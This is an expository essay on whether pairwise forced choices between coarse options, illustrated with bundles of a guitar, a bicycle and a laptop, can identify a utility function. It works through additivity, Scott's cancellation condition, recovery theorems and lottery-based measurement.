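# Whether pairwise comparisons of coarse options can identify a utility function

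## What a comparison records and what identifying a utility function means

A utility function assigns a number to every option a person might have, with higher numbers for the options the person likes better. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to predict what people will choose and to judge which outcomes are better for them. Researchers can't observe the numbers directly, so they infer them, and one of the simplest ways is to offer two options at a time and ask which the person would take. For example, someone might choose between a job at a hospital in Leeds and a job at a school in Cardiff. Market researchers ask people to compare bundles of goods, and companies that build chatbots ask them to compare two complete answers to the same request. How much of a utility function do these choices determine?

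A coarse option is one that a person can take only whole and that has no slightly different alternative available. The two jobs are coarse options because nobody can take nine tenths of the hospital post and one tenth of the school post, and there is usually no third offer that matches the hospital post except for a slightly longer holiday. The usual way to measure how much one thing is worth in terms of another is to adjust one of them a little at a time until the person no longer minds which they get. This method doesn't work for coarse options because they can't be adjusted in small steps.

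### Eight bundles

Suppose a person can receive any combination of a guitar (g), a bicycle (b) and a laptop (l). Each item is either in the bundle or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 bundles, from nothing to gbl, which has all three. These form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs.

In 19 of those pairs, one bundle contains the other. (The empty bundle is contained in seven others, each single item in three, and each two-item bundle in one, and 7 + 9 + 3 = 19.) If every item is worth having whatever else comes with it, the person prefers the larger bundle in all 19 pairs, and there is no need to ask about them. This is a mild assumption about the person, though someone who lives in a single room might well prefer gl to gbl. Of the nine remaining pairs, three compare one item with another, three compare one two-item bundle with another, and three compare an item with the other two together (g with bl,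 b with gl, and l with gb).

The person answers all nine questions, and the answers give this order, from worst to best:

nothing, g, b, l, gb, gl, bl, gbl

Anyone who knew that the person likes the laptop best and the guitar least could guess most of these answers, but not that the person prefers the two lesser items together to the laptop (gb over l).

### Preference, indifference and indecision

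Theorists usually start from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means the person finds A at least as good as B. The person strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. If both hold, the person is indifferent. They find the two options equally good, and a slight improvement to either one settles the choice. If neither holds, the person is undecided, and a slight improvement to one option need not create a preference.

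Behavioural tests for indecision start from that last difference, but the eight bundles include no slight improvements to offer. For example, adding a spare set of strings to the guitar might show whether someone who cannot choose between g and b is indifferent or undecided, but the list has no such option.

Preferences are complete if, for every two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Economists commonly assume completeness, which rules out indecision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives some reasons to doubt this assumption. A person who has to pick one of five objects and knows which she likes best has no need to rank the other four. She may also be unable to say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If she learns more or thinks harder, she can fill some of these gaps in only one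 way and others in several ways, and there may be some she cannot fill at all.

Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the preferences in the example are transitive, five of the nine answers (b over g, l over b, gb over l, gl over gb, bl over gl) imply the other four. The other four questions are still worth asking, because the answers could have contradicted the five. A contradiction would be a cycle, a chain of choices that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

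### What a forced choice leaves open

The person in the example had to name one bundle in each pair. This is a forced choice, a comparison in which "equal" and "undecided" are not permitted answers. Forced choices produce tidy data, but the data are harder to interpret. Someone who names gb over l may strictly prefer gb, or they may be indifferent or undecided and have picked gb because the rules required an answer.

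In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) allow for indifference in their model. An experimenter, Alice, shows a subject, Bob, a series of pairs, and Bob must choose exactly one option from each. Since he might have been just as happy with the other option, Alice may conclude only that he finds the chosen option at least as good as the rejected one. A preference therefore fits the data if it never ranks the rejected option strictly above the chosen one.

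Almost any set of choices meets this standard. In their words, "complete indifference rationalizes any observed behavior". A utility function that assigns 0 to all eight bundles fits the nine answers, and it would fit the nine opposite answers too. It would even fit a cycle, because a person who finds A, B and C equally good makes no mistake in choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. So if a choice shows only weak preference, no set of forced choices can count against the claim that the person has a utility function.

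A researcher could avoid this problem by treating every choice as a strict preference. A cycle would then refute the claim, and total indifference would no longer fit the data. But this rules out ties by assumption. If the person in the example was indifferent between gb and l and named gb because it came first on the page, the researcher would wrongly record a preference for gb.

Asking Bob the same question many times may not show whether he prefers one option or is indifferent. Chambers and colleagues also study a Bob who makes errors. They assume that he picks a strictly preferred option more than half the time, but assume nothing about how he chooses when he is indifferent. Under those assumptions, a Bob who names gb in 70 of 100 trials could be indifferent and still tend to pick gb. Ruling this out requires a further assumption, and Chambers and colleagues state that Alice must limit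 in advance the class of preferences she will consider. Their main limit concerns preferences near each option, so it does not help when the options have no near neighbours.

For the eight bundles, the simplest approach is to assume that all nine answers express strict preferences, although nothing in the answers supports this assumption.

### Order, size and sums

A utility function represents a person's preferences if, for every pair of options, it gives the preferred option the higher number, or gives both the same number when the person is indifferent. The following three functions represent the order in the example.

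| Bundle | Position in the order | Sum, with g = 2, b = 3, l = 4 | Square of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| l | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| gb | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| gl | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| bl | 6 | 7 | 49 |
| gbl | 7 | 9 | 81 |

All three columns rise from top to bottom, so all three agree with every answer. If the numbers are only meant to agree with the answers, utility is ordinal, which means that any other numbers in the same order would do as well.

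In a cardinal utility function, ratios of differences also have meaning, as they do for temperature. The gap between 41°C and 43°C equals the gap between 27°C and 29°C, and the two gaps remain equal in Fahrenheit because the scales differ only in their zero and their unit. The columns of the table differ in more than that. In the middle column, the steps from l to gb and from gb to gl are both 1, but in the last column they are 9 and 11. Whether the two steps are really equal depends on the strength of the person's preferences, which the nine answers don't measure. The standard remedy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, is to ask about gambles. If a person prefers the bicycle for certain to an even chance of the guitar or the laptop, that preference provides information about the sizes of utility differences that no comparison of sure bundles can provide.

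Utility is additive if a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its items. The middle column is additive by construction. The first column is not, because the guitar is worth 1 and the bicycle 2, but the pair is worth 4. The last column is not additive either, because the same two items are worth 4 and 9, but the pair is worth 25. Squaring the middle column's numbers preserved their order but not additivity. Moscati (2005) reports in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* that the economist Vilfredo Pareto made this point in 1906. Additivity is a cardinal property, because a transformation that preserves the order can make an additive function non-additive. Pareto added that only linear transformations preserve additivity, but he had in mind goods in continuously variable amounts. His claim is not true for eight coarse bundles, since g = 3, b = 4 and l = 5 also give the right order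 by addition and are not a rescaling of 2, 3 and 4.

### Where indifference curves and revealed preference come from

Economists started with the most demanding kind of utility and only later dropped some of its assumptions to reach the ordinal kind. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons in England and Léon Walras in Switzerland wrote utility as a cardinal, additive function of the amounts a person consumes, although Jevons admitted that nobody could measure it.

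Additivity was the first assumption to be attacked. It implies that the value of a bow does not depend on whether one owns a violin. Francis Edgeworth dropped it in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) to analyse exchange between people for whom the values of goods do interact. For this he invented the indifference line, which joins all the combinations of two goods that a person finds equally good. He meant it to replace the additive assumption, and was content to keep treating utility as a quantity.

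Pareto used the same device for a different purpose. After 1900 he tried to rebuild the theory of demand without measurable utility, arguing that no one had a sound way to measure it, and he treated the numbers as showing only rank. According to Moscati, he did not fully succeed, because he kept using arguments that make sense only for cardinal utility. John Hicks and Roy Allen resumed the project in 1934, aiming to remove cardinal utility from economics altogether.

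Four years later Paul Samuelson applied their criticism to their own tools. Economists had stopped claiming to know by introspection how utility behaves, and he asked why they should still claim to know how indifference behaves. He argued that talk of indifference was either circular or in need of further proof. He proposed to start again from choices alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and the approach became known as revealed preference. Its core rule is that a person who chooses A when B is available chooses B only when A is not. The rule constrains choices when the sets of available options overlap, as a shopper's affordable baskets do when prices change. It forbids nothing when an experimenter presents each pair only once, so even a cycle of choices satisfies it.

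In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands reads the whole sequence as a series of attempts to bring the theory closer to what can be observed, and finds that economists never agreed on what was observable. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes even the last stage as a broad programme containing several sharply different theories. The ambiguity of the forced choice is a small instance of the same problem, since we observe only that the person named gb and interpret this as a preference for gb.

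### Four questions about identification

"Do comparisons identify a utility function?" runs several questions together, and the answers can differ.

One question is whether any utility function fits the answers. On the strict reading, the table shows that one does for the eight bundles. If the nine answers had contained a cycle, no function could have fitted them.

Another question is whether only one function fits. Even with perfect data, more than one always does, just as there is always more than one temperature scale. The useful question is therefore how much the functions that fit can differ. If they differ only in their zero and unit, the data determine cardinal utility. If any numbers in the right order fit, the data determine only the order. A claim that some kind of data identifies utility is therefore incomplete unless it states which differences it allows. A utility function is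 identified if complete and perfect data of the stated kind determine it up to those differences.

Nobody has complete and perfect data about a large set of options, so it matters whether estimates from finite data come closer to the truth as the data grow. If they do, the preference or utility function is recoverable, which is a stronger demand than identification. Chambers and colleagues point out that work in decision theory often discusses identification while presuming access to the person's full preference relation, and that little is known about how estimates from a limited number of pairwise choices behave. Their own theorems recover the order of the options but not the sizes of the differences between them. For eight bundles and a person who never errs, recoverability demands no more than identification, because 28 answers cover every pair. It demands more if the list of options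 is endless or the person sometimes names the bundle they like less.

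## What consistent comparisons of a finite list determine

If a person's answers about a finite list are complete and transitive, some utility function fits them. One such function assigns each option the number of options on the list that the person likes less. If the person prefers A to B, then by transitivity they also prefer A to everything they like less than B. A's number counts all of those options and B itself, so it is higher than B's by at least one. If the person is indifferent between A and B, the same options rank below each, so the two numbers are equal. Completeness rules out any other case. For the eight bundles, the numbers run from 0 for nothing to 7 for gbl, as shown in the "position in the order" column of the earlier table.

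These numbers are only ordinal, so any strictly increasing relabelling of them fits equally well. Even if we fix the scale by giving "nothing" the value 0 and gbl the value 1, the other six numbers can be anywhere between 0 and 1 as long as they keep their order, so the laptop could be worth 0.004 or 0.996. The person has already answered every question the list allows, so no further comparison can determine these values.

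### How many questions a ranking takes

A researcher who assumes the person's preferences are transitive can skip many of the pairs. She adds the options to a ranking one at a time, comparing each with the middle option of the ranking so far, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on until she finds its place. This takes at most 17 questions for eight options, which form 28 pairs, and at most 573 for a hundred options, which form 4,950. No method can do much better. Leaving out ties, n options have n! possible orders, and in the worst case each answer rules out no more than half of those still possible. She may therefore need at least log₂ n! questions, which grows roughly as n log₂ n. For a hundred options that minimum is 525.

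This method never asks a question whose answer already follows from earlier ones, so no answer can contradict the rest. Someone whose choices form a cycle would still get a consistent ranking, and quite possibly a different one if the questions had come in a different order. To detect such cycles, the researcher has to ask some questions that look redundant, and she then needs a way to fit a ranking to conflicting answers.

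If she stops early, her answers leave the order of some pairs undetermined. Transitivity may settle a pair she hasn't asked about. If it doesn't, some rankings that fit all her answers place one option higher, while others place the other higher. Suppose she has asked nothing about the eight bundles and assumes only that a person prefers any bundle to a smaller one inside it. Then 48 strict rankings are possible. Once she learns the order of the three single items, eight remain. She doesn't yet know which of these is the person's ranking, but the person may well have a firm preference in every pair.

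### What additivity adds

If utility is additive, the three values g, b and l determine the other five, and most of the 28 answers are redundant. We can see this by moving up the ranking one option at a time.

| Step up the ranking | What it requires |
|---|---|
| nothing to g | g > 0 |
| g to b | b > g |
| b to l | l > b |
| l to gb | g + b > l |
| gb to gl | l > b |
| gl to bl | b > g |
| bl to gbl | g > 0 |

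The whole ranking holds exactly when g is positive, b exceeds g, l exceeds b, and g + b exceeds l. Additivity also restricts the rankings a person can have. Only 12 of the 48 rankings satisfy it, because there are six ways to order the single items, and under additivity each order leaves open only whether the two lesser items together rank above the best one.

With the laptop as the unit, l = 1 and the conditions become g < b < 1 and g + b > 1. These imply the first condition, that g is positive. On a graph of (g, b), the values that fit form the inside of a triangle with corners at (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1). The edges don't fit because two bundles tie on each edge. Here are three points from inside the triangle.

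| | g | b | l | gb | gl | bl | gbl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the corner (0, 1) | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| In the middle | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Near the corner (1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 2.97 |

All three rows agree with all 28 answers, and the person has no more comparisons to give. The guitar may therefore be worth almost nothing or almost as much as the laptop.

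The answers do imply a little about sizes. The bicycle must be worth more than half a laptop. Adding a guitar must be worth more than trading the bicycle for the laptop, since g + b > l means g > l − b. But the answers don't determine whether trading the guitar for the bicycle is a bigger improvement than trading the bicycle for the laptop. It is much bigger in the first row of the table (0.97 against 0.01), but smaller if g is 0.5 and b is 0.6 (0.1 against 0.4).

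More items can narrow the range. Suppose the list also includes a radio (r), and the true values are 1.5 for the radio, 2 for the guitar, 3 for the bicycle and 4 for the laptop. The person prefers g to r, and gr to b, so b is less than g + r, which is less than 2g. They also prefer l to gr, and lr to gb. Adding the inequalities for these two preferences gives 2g + b < 2l. These two limits cut the triangle to a third of its area, and the guitar must now be worth between one third and two thirds of a laptop. The other comparisons involving the radio do not reduce the area further.

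The comparisons still leave a region of possible utilities. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) describes the general case, in which a strict ranking with one additive representation has a whole convex set of them, so any weighted average of two that fit also fits. Comparisons that include lotteries, sums of money or repeated copies of an item would narrow the set further. Suppes and Zanotti (1976), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence of a Unique Measure Strictly Agreeing*, prove that suitably consistent comparisons with unlimited repeats leave only one measure.

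### A ranking with no additive utility

Much of this theory was developed for probability, where the same mathematics applies. Possible outcomes take the place of items, and events take the place of bundles. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes, just as the value of an additive bundle is the sum of the values of its items. The statistician Bruno de Finetti asked when judgements of the form "this event is at least as likely as that one" could come from a probability measure, and he proposed a test. For bundles, the test is that adding the same extra items to both must not change the person's preference between them. Someone who prefers the bicycle to the guitar, but prefers the guitar and laptop to the bicycle and laptop, fails the test.

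Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, reports that for up to four items, every strict ranking of bundles that passes this test and puts the empty bundle last has an additive utility. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg constructed a ranking of the bundles of five items that passes the test but has no additive utility. Their example disproved de Finetti's conjecture that any ordering that passes the test and meets a few basic conditions can be represented by a probability measure.

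Slinko gives an example of such a ranking. Call the five items guitar, bicycle, laptop, camera (c) and tent (t). From worst to best, the ranking begins:

nothing, g, b, l, gb, gl, c, gc, bl, t, gbl, bc, lc, gt, gbc, bt, glc

De Finetti's test fixes the order of the other fifteen bundles. The bundles made only from the guitar, the bicycle and the laptop come in the same order as in the running example, so no one could have detected the problem from the person's first 28 answers. The problem comes from four comparisons.

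| Preferred | Rejected | What additivity requires |
|---|---|---|
| c | gl | c > g + l |
| bl | gc | b + l > g + c |
| gt | lc | g + t > l + c |
| glc | bt | g + l + c > b + t |

Adding the four inequalities gives the same sum, 2g + b + 2l + 2c + t, on both sides. This sum would have to be greater than itself, so no values for the five items can satisfy all four inequalities.

The person still has a utility function, because the counting argument works for these 32 bundles as it does for any other list, but they don't have an additive one. An additive function comes close in this example. The values g = 2, b = 4, l = 5, c = 7 and t = 10 turn the four comparisons into ties and never put a rejected bundle above a preferred one. According to *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011), a near fit of this kind always exists for five items, but not for six. Slinko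 reports a computer search that found 5,202 rankings of six items with no such fit.

This person's ranking is better read as evidence that their utility is not additive than as a mistake. Slinko, who writes about bets, holds that a fully rational agent would never accept a set of bets that cancel out in this way. That is reasonable for bets, because their payoffs add up, but much less convincing for bundles. Suppose four people with this ranking own gl, gc, lc and bt. They can pool their eight items and redistribute them as c, bl, gt and glc, which leaves all four better off. People with identical additive tastes could never do this, since the total value of the items would stay the same, but gains from trade are hardly a sign of irrationality.

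### Scott's condition

*Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) recounts that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found what has to be added to de Finetti's test, and that the logician Dana Scott restated it in 1964 in the language of linear algebra. The condition concerns any two lists of bundles of the same length, A₁, …, Aₖ and B₁, …, Bₖ, in which bundles may repeat but every item occurs as many times in the first list as in the second. If the person finds every Aᵢ at least as good as Bᵢ, then they must not find any Aᵢ strictly better than Bᵢ. A complete and transitive ranking of a finite list has an additive utility if and only if it meets this condition.

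De Finetti's test covers one case with lists of length two. If the person prefers A to B but prefers B with some extra items to A with the same extra items, then the two preferred bundles together contain the same items as the two rejected bundles. The five-item ranking passes every check of this kind but fails a check with lists of length four.

The condition is necessary. If utility were additive, the two lists would have the same total value, because they contain the same items. But the first list would also have a higher total, because it is never worse in any comparison and is better in at least one. Fishburn notes in *Additive measurement* that cancelling the common terms leaves the contradiction 0 > 0.

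Conversely, if the answers satisfy Scott's condition, some additive utility fits them. The proof uses a fact about linear inequalities. Each answer can be written as a row of numbers, with 1 for an item only in the preferred bundle, −1 for an item only in the rejected one, and 0 for the rest. In the three-item example, a preference for gb over l becomes (1, 1, −1), which stands for g + b − l > 0. An indifference gives an equation in the same way. An additive utility is a set of values that satisfies all the rows. If no such values exist, some whole-number combination of the rows adds up to 0 > 0. Two lists that violate Scott's condition can be built from this combination by including each answer as many times as the combination uses it.

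A researcher can always prove whether an additive utility exists. If one does, she can give its values, and if not, she can point to a handful of answers that contradict each other. In practice, standard linear programming software finds one or the other directly, so she doesn't need to go through the lists by hand.

Slinko reports that no finite number of these cancellation conditions is enough to guarantee additivity for lists of every size. For n items, showing a contradiction with additivity never takes more than n + 1 different comparisons, but for some rankings it takes at least n − 1. With seven items, some rankings contain seven comparisons that together contradict additivity, but no six that do.

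The method also works when the researcher hasn't asked about every pair. She writes down rows only for the answers she has, and Fishburn notes that essentially the same argument applies after a slight change to the condition. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) considers incomplete orders in which some comparisons are strict and others are only "at least as likely". Forced choices can produce a record like that if the researcher treats some answers as strict preferences and others as weak ones. A contradiction must then include at least one strict answer, because total indifference fits any record with only weak answers, as it did for Bob.

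### Why uniqueness needs exact ties

A strict ranking can never determine an additive utility, however many items it covers, except in the trivial case of a single item. Each strict answer holds by some margin, and a finite list of answers has a smallest margin. Small enough changes to the items' values therefore leave every answer the same, which is why the triangle has an interior.

Ties, unlike strict preferences, can make the additive utility unique apart from its unit. Suppose the person could answer "equal" and judged the guitar as good as the bicycle. The fitting values would then lie on the line g = b. If they also judged gb as good as l, the values would lie on g + b = 1 too. The two lines meet at one point, where the guitar and the bicycle are each worth half a laptop. With n items there are n unknown values and one free unit, so determining the utility takes n − 1 ties that don't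 follow from one another. A tie between gl and bl would add nothing to the first tie, since it also gives g = b.

Fishburn and Roberts study this for options described by several attributes in *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* (1988), and they too trace uniqueness to indifferences that supply independent linear equations. General conditions for uniqueness are harder to state in terms of the ranking itself. Their *Axioms for unique subjective probability on finite sets* (1989) discusses three sets of axioms for the probability version. Two use simple conditions that guarantee a unique measure but exclude some rankings that have one. The third is much more complicated, but it is satisfied by exactly the rankings that have a unique measure.

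For three items that are all worth something, only two patterns can be unique. Either all three items are equal, or two equal items together match the third. *Unique subjective probability on finite sets* (1989) reports that in the probability version, the number of unique measures is small for short lists and grows rapidly as lists get longer. But the unique cases are isolated points, so comparisons will not identify someone whose values lie anywhere else.

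In the running example, identifying the utility function depends on luck. A person who values the guitar at 2, the bicycle at 3 and the laptop at 4 has no ties among the eight bundles, so even truthful answers are consistent with every point in the triangle. If the radio is added back with a value of exactly 1 instead of 1.5, the person is indifferent between gr and b, between br and l, and between gb and lr. These three ties force the values into the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4, which identifies the utility function up to its unit. With a radio worth 1.01, there would be no ties, and the answers would again determine only a region. The researcher can't adjust the radio's value until ties appear, and if she uses forced choices, she won't see the ties that exist.

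In *Comment on Peter C. Fishburn, The Axioms of Subjective Probability* (1986), the philosopher Patrick Suppes pointed out that the known conditions for a measure to exist on a finite list don't make it unique, though it is easy to give special conditions that do, such as all the basic outcomes being equally likely. He suspected that a fully general condition, if anyone found one, might well be uninteresting. He concluded that finite collections of events with only an ordering are probably the wrong place to develop a theory of subjective probability.

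## What changes when the options are dense instead of coarse

Suppose the options are combinations of coffee and sugar in any quantities, so that every option has others arbitrarily close to it. A researcher can ask only finitely many questions, but as she asks more, she can test options closer and closer to every option in the range. In the limit, the tested options are dense. A utility function is harder to guarantee with dense options than with a finite list, but when one exists, comparisons reveal much more about the preferences it represents.

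### Continuity

Completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function on a finite list of options, but not on amounts of coffee and sugar that can vary continuously. The standard counterexample is a lexicographic preference, in which the person wants as much coffee as possible and considers sugar only when two options contain the same amount of coffee.

If the amounts are whole grams from 0 to 9, this person has a utility function. Ten times the coffee plus the sugar works, because one more gram of coffee then outweighs any difference in sugar. A lexicographic ranking of the eight bundles, with the laptop first, then the bicycle, then the guitar, also has a utility function (l = 4, b = 2, g = 1).

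If the amounts can vary continuously, no utility function exists. Suppose there were one. For each amount of coffee, the person prefers having it with a gram of sugar to having it with none, so there is a gap between the two utilities. The gaps for different amounts of coffee can't overlap, because the person prefers more coffee however much sugar comes with it. Every gap contains a fraction, so each amount of coffee would have a fraction of its own. All the fractions can be put in a list, so the amounts of coffee could be listed too, but no list can include every amount in a continuous range.

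The economist Gerard Debreu found a condition that excludes such cases. A preference is continuous if, whenever a person strictly prefers A to B, they also strictly prefer every option close enough to A to every option close enough to B. The coffee drinker's preference is not continuous. They prefer 5 grams of coffee with sugar to 5 grams without, but if the first option loses any coffee, they prefer the second. In 1954 Debreu showed that a complete, transitive and continuous preference over divisible goods always has a continuous utility function.

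On a finite list, continuity doesn't rule out any preferences. The only option very close to the laptop is the laptop itself, so if someone prefers the laptop to the bicycle, continuity doesn't constrain how they rank any other pair. This is why a utility function can represent the lexicographic ranking on a finite list.

An additive utility, by contrast, is easier to guarantee when goods are divisible. Suppose a person has continuous preferences over three or more divisible goods, all of which matter to them. Debreu showed in 1960 that these preferences have an additive utility if the person's preferences over some of the goods never depend on the fixed amounts of the others. This condition is de Finetti's test, which was not enough for five whole items.

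The additive utility is also unique apart from its zero and unit, because the researcher can create exact ties, which occur on a coarse list only by luck. She finds how much extra sugar makes up for losing one gram of coffee. She then starts from that larger amount of sugar and finds how much more makes up for losing the same gram. The two additions of sugar must be worth the same, so by repeating this she can measure sugar in equal steps of utility.

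### Recovering the order from forced choices

Density does not resolve the ambiguity of any single forced choice, but Chambers and colleagues prove that the ambiguity can disappear in the limit. In their experiment, Alice keeps adding pairs, and at each stage she picks any preference that fits all of Bob's choices so far. Apart from some technical assumptions about the range of options, they need three conditions:

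- The tested options become dense in the whole range.
- Alice eventually asks about every pair of tested options.
- She considers only a closed set of locally strict preferences, and at every stage one of them fits.

The preferences she picks then converge to a single preference, and any others that fit would have converged to the same one. If Bob has a preference in the set she considers, the limit is his preference. The limit needn't be transitive.

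A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, as close to x and y as one likes, with x′ strictly better than y′. In other words, one can break any tie by changing the options by an arbitrarily small amount. Total indifference is not locally strict. If sugar is the only good, the preferences of someone who is equally happy with any amount between 4 and 6 grams are not locally strict either. A set of preferences is closed if no sequence of preferences in the set converges to a preference outside it.

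Local strictness turns a weak disagreement between preferences into a strict one. Suppose Alice is considering two different locally strict preferences. For some pair (x, y), the first ranks x at least as high as y, while the second ranks y strictly above x. Because the first is locally strict, it ranks x′ strictly above y′ for some nearby pair (x′, y′). By continuity, the two preferences strictly disagree about every pair close enough to (x′, y′). Since the tested options are dense, Alice eventually asks about such a pair, and Bob's choice rules out one of the two preferences.

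The need for a closed set is less obvious, and Chambers and colleagues give an example. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and Bob prefers larger numbers. Alice considers every locally strict preference, but never asks about 0. Consider a utility function that falls linearly from 1 at 0 to 0 at some small number 1/k, then rises linearly to 1 at 1. If 1/k is smaller than every number Alice has asked about so far, this function fits all of Bob's answers, because it rises from 1/k to 1. But it gives 0 the same utility as 1, although 0 is Bob's least preferred option and 1 is his most preferred.

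As Alice asks about smaller numbers, she can keep fitting the answers by making k larger. Her estimates converge, but to a preference under which 0 is as good as every other number. This preference is not locally strict, so it lies outside the set she was considering. She never learns where Bob ranks 0, although she has tested numbers as close to it as she likes. She could avoid the problem by assuming from the start that Bob prefers more to less, since that excludes all the misleading functions. For bundles of divisible goods, Chambers and colleagues show that a similar assumption, combined with a weak form of transitivity, gives a closed set of locally strict preferences.

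The eight bundles fail for a different reason, because no preference over them is locally strict. The guitar is at least as good as itself, so local strictness would require two options close to the guitar, one strictly better than the other. But the only option close to the guitar is the guitar itself. The same argument rules out any set with an isolated option, so every list of coarse options fails this condition. The other conditions are easy to satisfy, because the eight bundles already include every option in the range, Alice can ask about all 28 pairs, and a finite set of possible rankings is automatically closed.

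If Bob makes errors, Alice's set may contain no preference that fits all his answers. She then picks the preference that contradicts the fewest of them. Chambers and colleagues call this the Kemeny-minimizing estimator, after a measure of the distance between rankings. It converges in probability to Bob's preference, provided that Alice draws the options at random from the whole range and almost never draws a pair between which he is indifferent. She doesn't need to know anything about his errors beyond the earlier assumption that he follows a strict preference more often than not. The condition on ties can easily fail with the eight bundles, because if he is indifferent between two of them, random draws will keep producing that pair.

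### From the order to the numbers

These theorems recover only the order of the options. To recover the relative sizes of the utility differences between them, a researcher needs a theory that makes the utility function unique apart from its zero and unit. According to *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023), even such a theory is not enough.

Their example can be adapted to the three items. Suppose Alice knows exactly how Bob ranks every lottery over them, and that he ranks lotteries by their average utility with g = 2, b = 3 and l = 4. At stage k of her study, she writes his utilities as 1 + 2/k, 1 + 3/k and 1 + 4/k. This changes only the zero and unit, so her numbers represent his preferences exactly at every stage. But as k grows, all three numbers approach 1, which would be the utilities of someone who doesn't care which item he gets. In the original example, the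 overall size of the utilities stays fixed, so a routine normalization doesn't prevent this problem.

Chambers and colleagues solve this problem by using amounts of money between a lowest and a highest sum. Since everyone is assumed to prefer more money, Alice knows the worst and best outcomes in advance and can give them the values 0 and 1 at every stage, which prevents the estimates from collapsing to a constant. They prove that, for a wide class of theories of choice under uncertainty, the utilities then converge whenever the estimated preferences do. If the theory also includes the person's beliefs about how likely different events are, the estimates of those beliefs converge too.

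The same repair works for lotteries over the eight bundles if the person likes the empty bundle least and gbl most. Alice can set the values of those two bundles at 0 and 1, and the other six values must then lie in between.

### Lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern provided the theory behind this approach in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They showed that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms ranks the lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The utility function is cardinal. Moscati explains in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that the axioms imply people have settled preferences over even complicated gambles, take probabilities at face value, and get no pleasure or displeasure from gambling itself.

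Even when goods can't be divided, lotteries add options close to each coarse bundle, such as a 99 per cent chance of a guitar instead of a guitar for certain. Chambers and colleagues show that expected-utility preferences over lotteries on a fixed list of prizes meet the conditions of their recovery theorem, as long as the person isn't indifferent between all the prizes.

A researcher can find the utilities by repeatedly halving the range in which each could lie. She offers the person a choice between the guitar for certain and a lottery that gives gbl with probability p and otherwise nothing. With the utility of gbl set to 1 and that of nothing set to 0, the lottery's expected utility is p, so the person takes the guitar if its utility is greater than p. Suppose the true values are additive, with g = 2, b = 3 and l = 4. The guitar's utility on this scale is then 2/(2 + 3 + 4) = 2/9, or about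 0.222.

| Question | Chance of gbl in the lottery | Choice | The guitar's utility lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | lottery | 0 and 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | lottery | 0 and 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | guitar | 1/8 and 1/4 |
| 4 | 3/16 | guitar | 3/16 and 1/4 |
| 5 | 7/32 | guitar | 7/32 and 1/4 |

Five questions narrow the guitar's utility to an interval 1/32 of the scale wide, and 30 questions do the same for all six bundles between nothing and gbl. Five questions about the laptop would place it between 14/32 and 15/32, so the guitar must be worth between 47 and 57 per cent of a laptop. The 28 comparisons of sure bundles left a triangle of values that fit. The third question about the guitar also separates two of the earlier utility functions that agreed on every sure comparison, because a person whose utilities are the squares of the sums would value the guitar at 4/81 of the scale and would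 take the lottery instead of the guitar.

Forced choices work well here. If the guitar and the lottery tie, the person's answer is arbitrary, but its only effect is to put the guitar's utility at the edge of the correct interval. The researcher doesn't need to find an exact tie because she can make the interval as small as she likes.

In return, she has to assume expected utility and decide what the numbers mean. Someone who dislikes risk may take the guitar over a one-in-three chance of everything even if the guitar adds less than a third as much to their life. Their answers to these questions don't let her separate how much they like the bundles from how they feel about risk. This may not matter for predicting which gambles they will accept, but it does matter for finding out how much better one sure bundle is than another.

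### Two experiments with small sums of money

Two teams tested whether people's choices between gambles are consistent enough to yield a utility scale. Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, ran the first experiment at Harvard in 1949 with ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. According to Moscati, the experimenters showed participants a poker hand and told them the odds of beating it by rolling five dice. Playing with real money, participants could decline the bet or accept it, winning a stated sum if they beat the hand and losing 5 cents if they didn't.

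Mosteller and Nogee gave the status quo a utility of 0 and the loss of 5 cents a utility of −1. For each of seven hands, they looked for the prize at which a participant accepted the bet half the time, which they counted as indifference. If the odds are 2 to 1 against winning, the participant wins with probability 1/3 and loses with probability 2/3. A prize with utility u makes the bet as good as declining when u/3 − 2/3 = 0, so u = 2. From the seven hands, they found the sums of money with utilities 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101. They used the frequency of acceptance only to find ties, not to measure how strong a preference was.

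Mosteller and Nogee obtained utility curves for all but one participant, an undergraduate whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to avoid risk, and the guardsmen tended to seek it. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices between more complicated bets involving two hands. The predictions were less accurate than the researchers had hoped, but were generally in the right direction.

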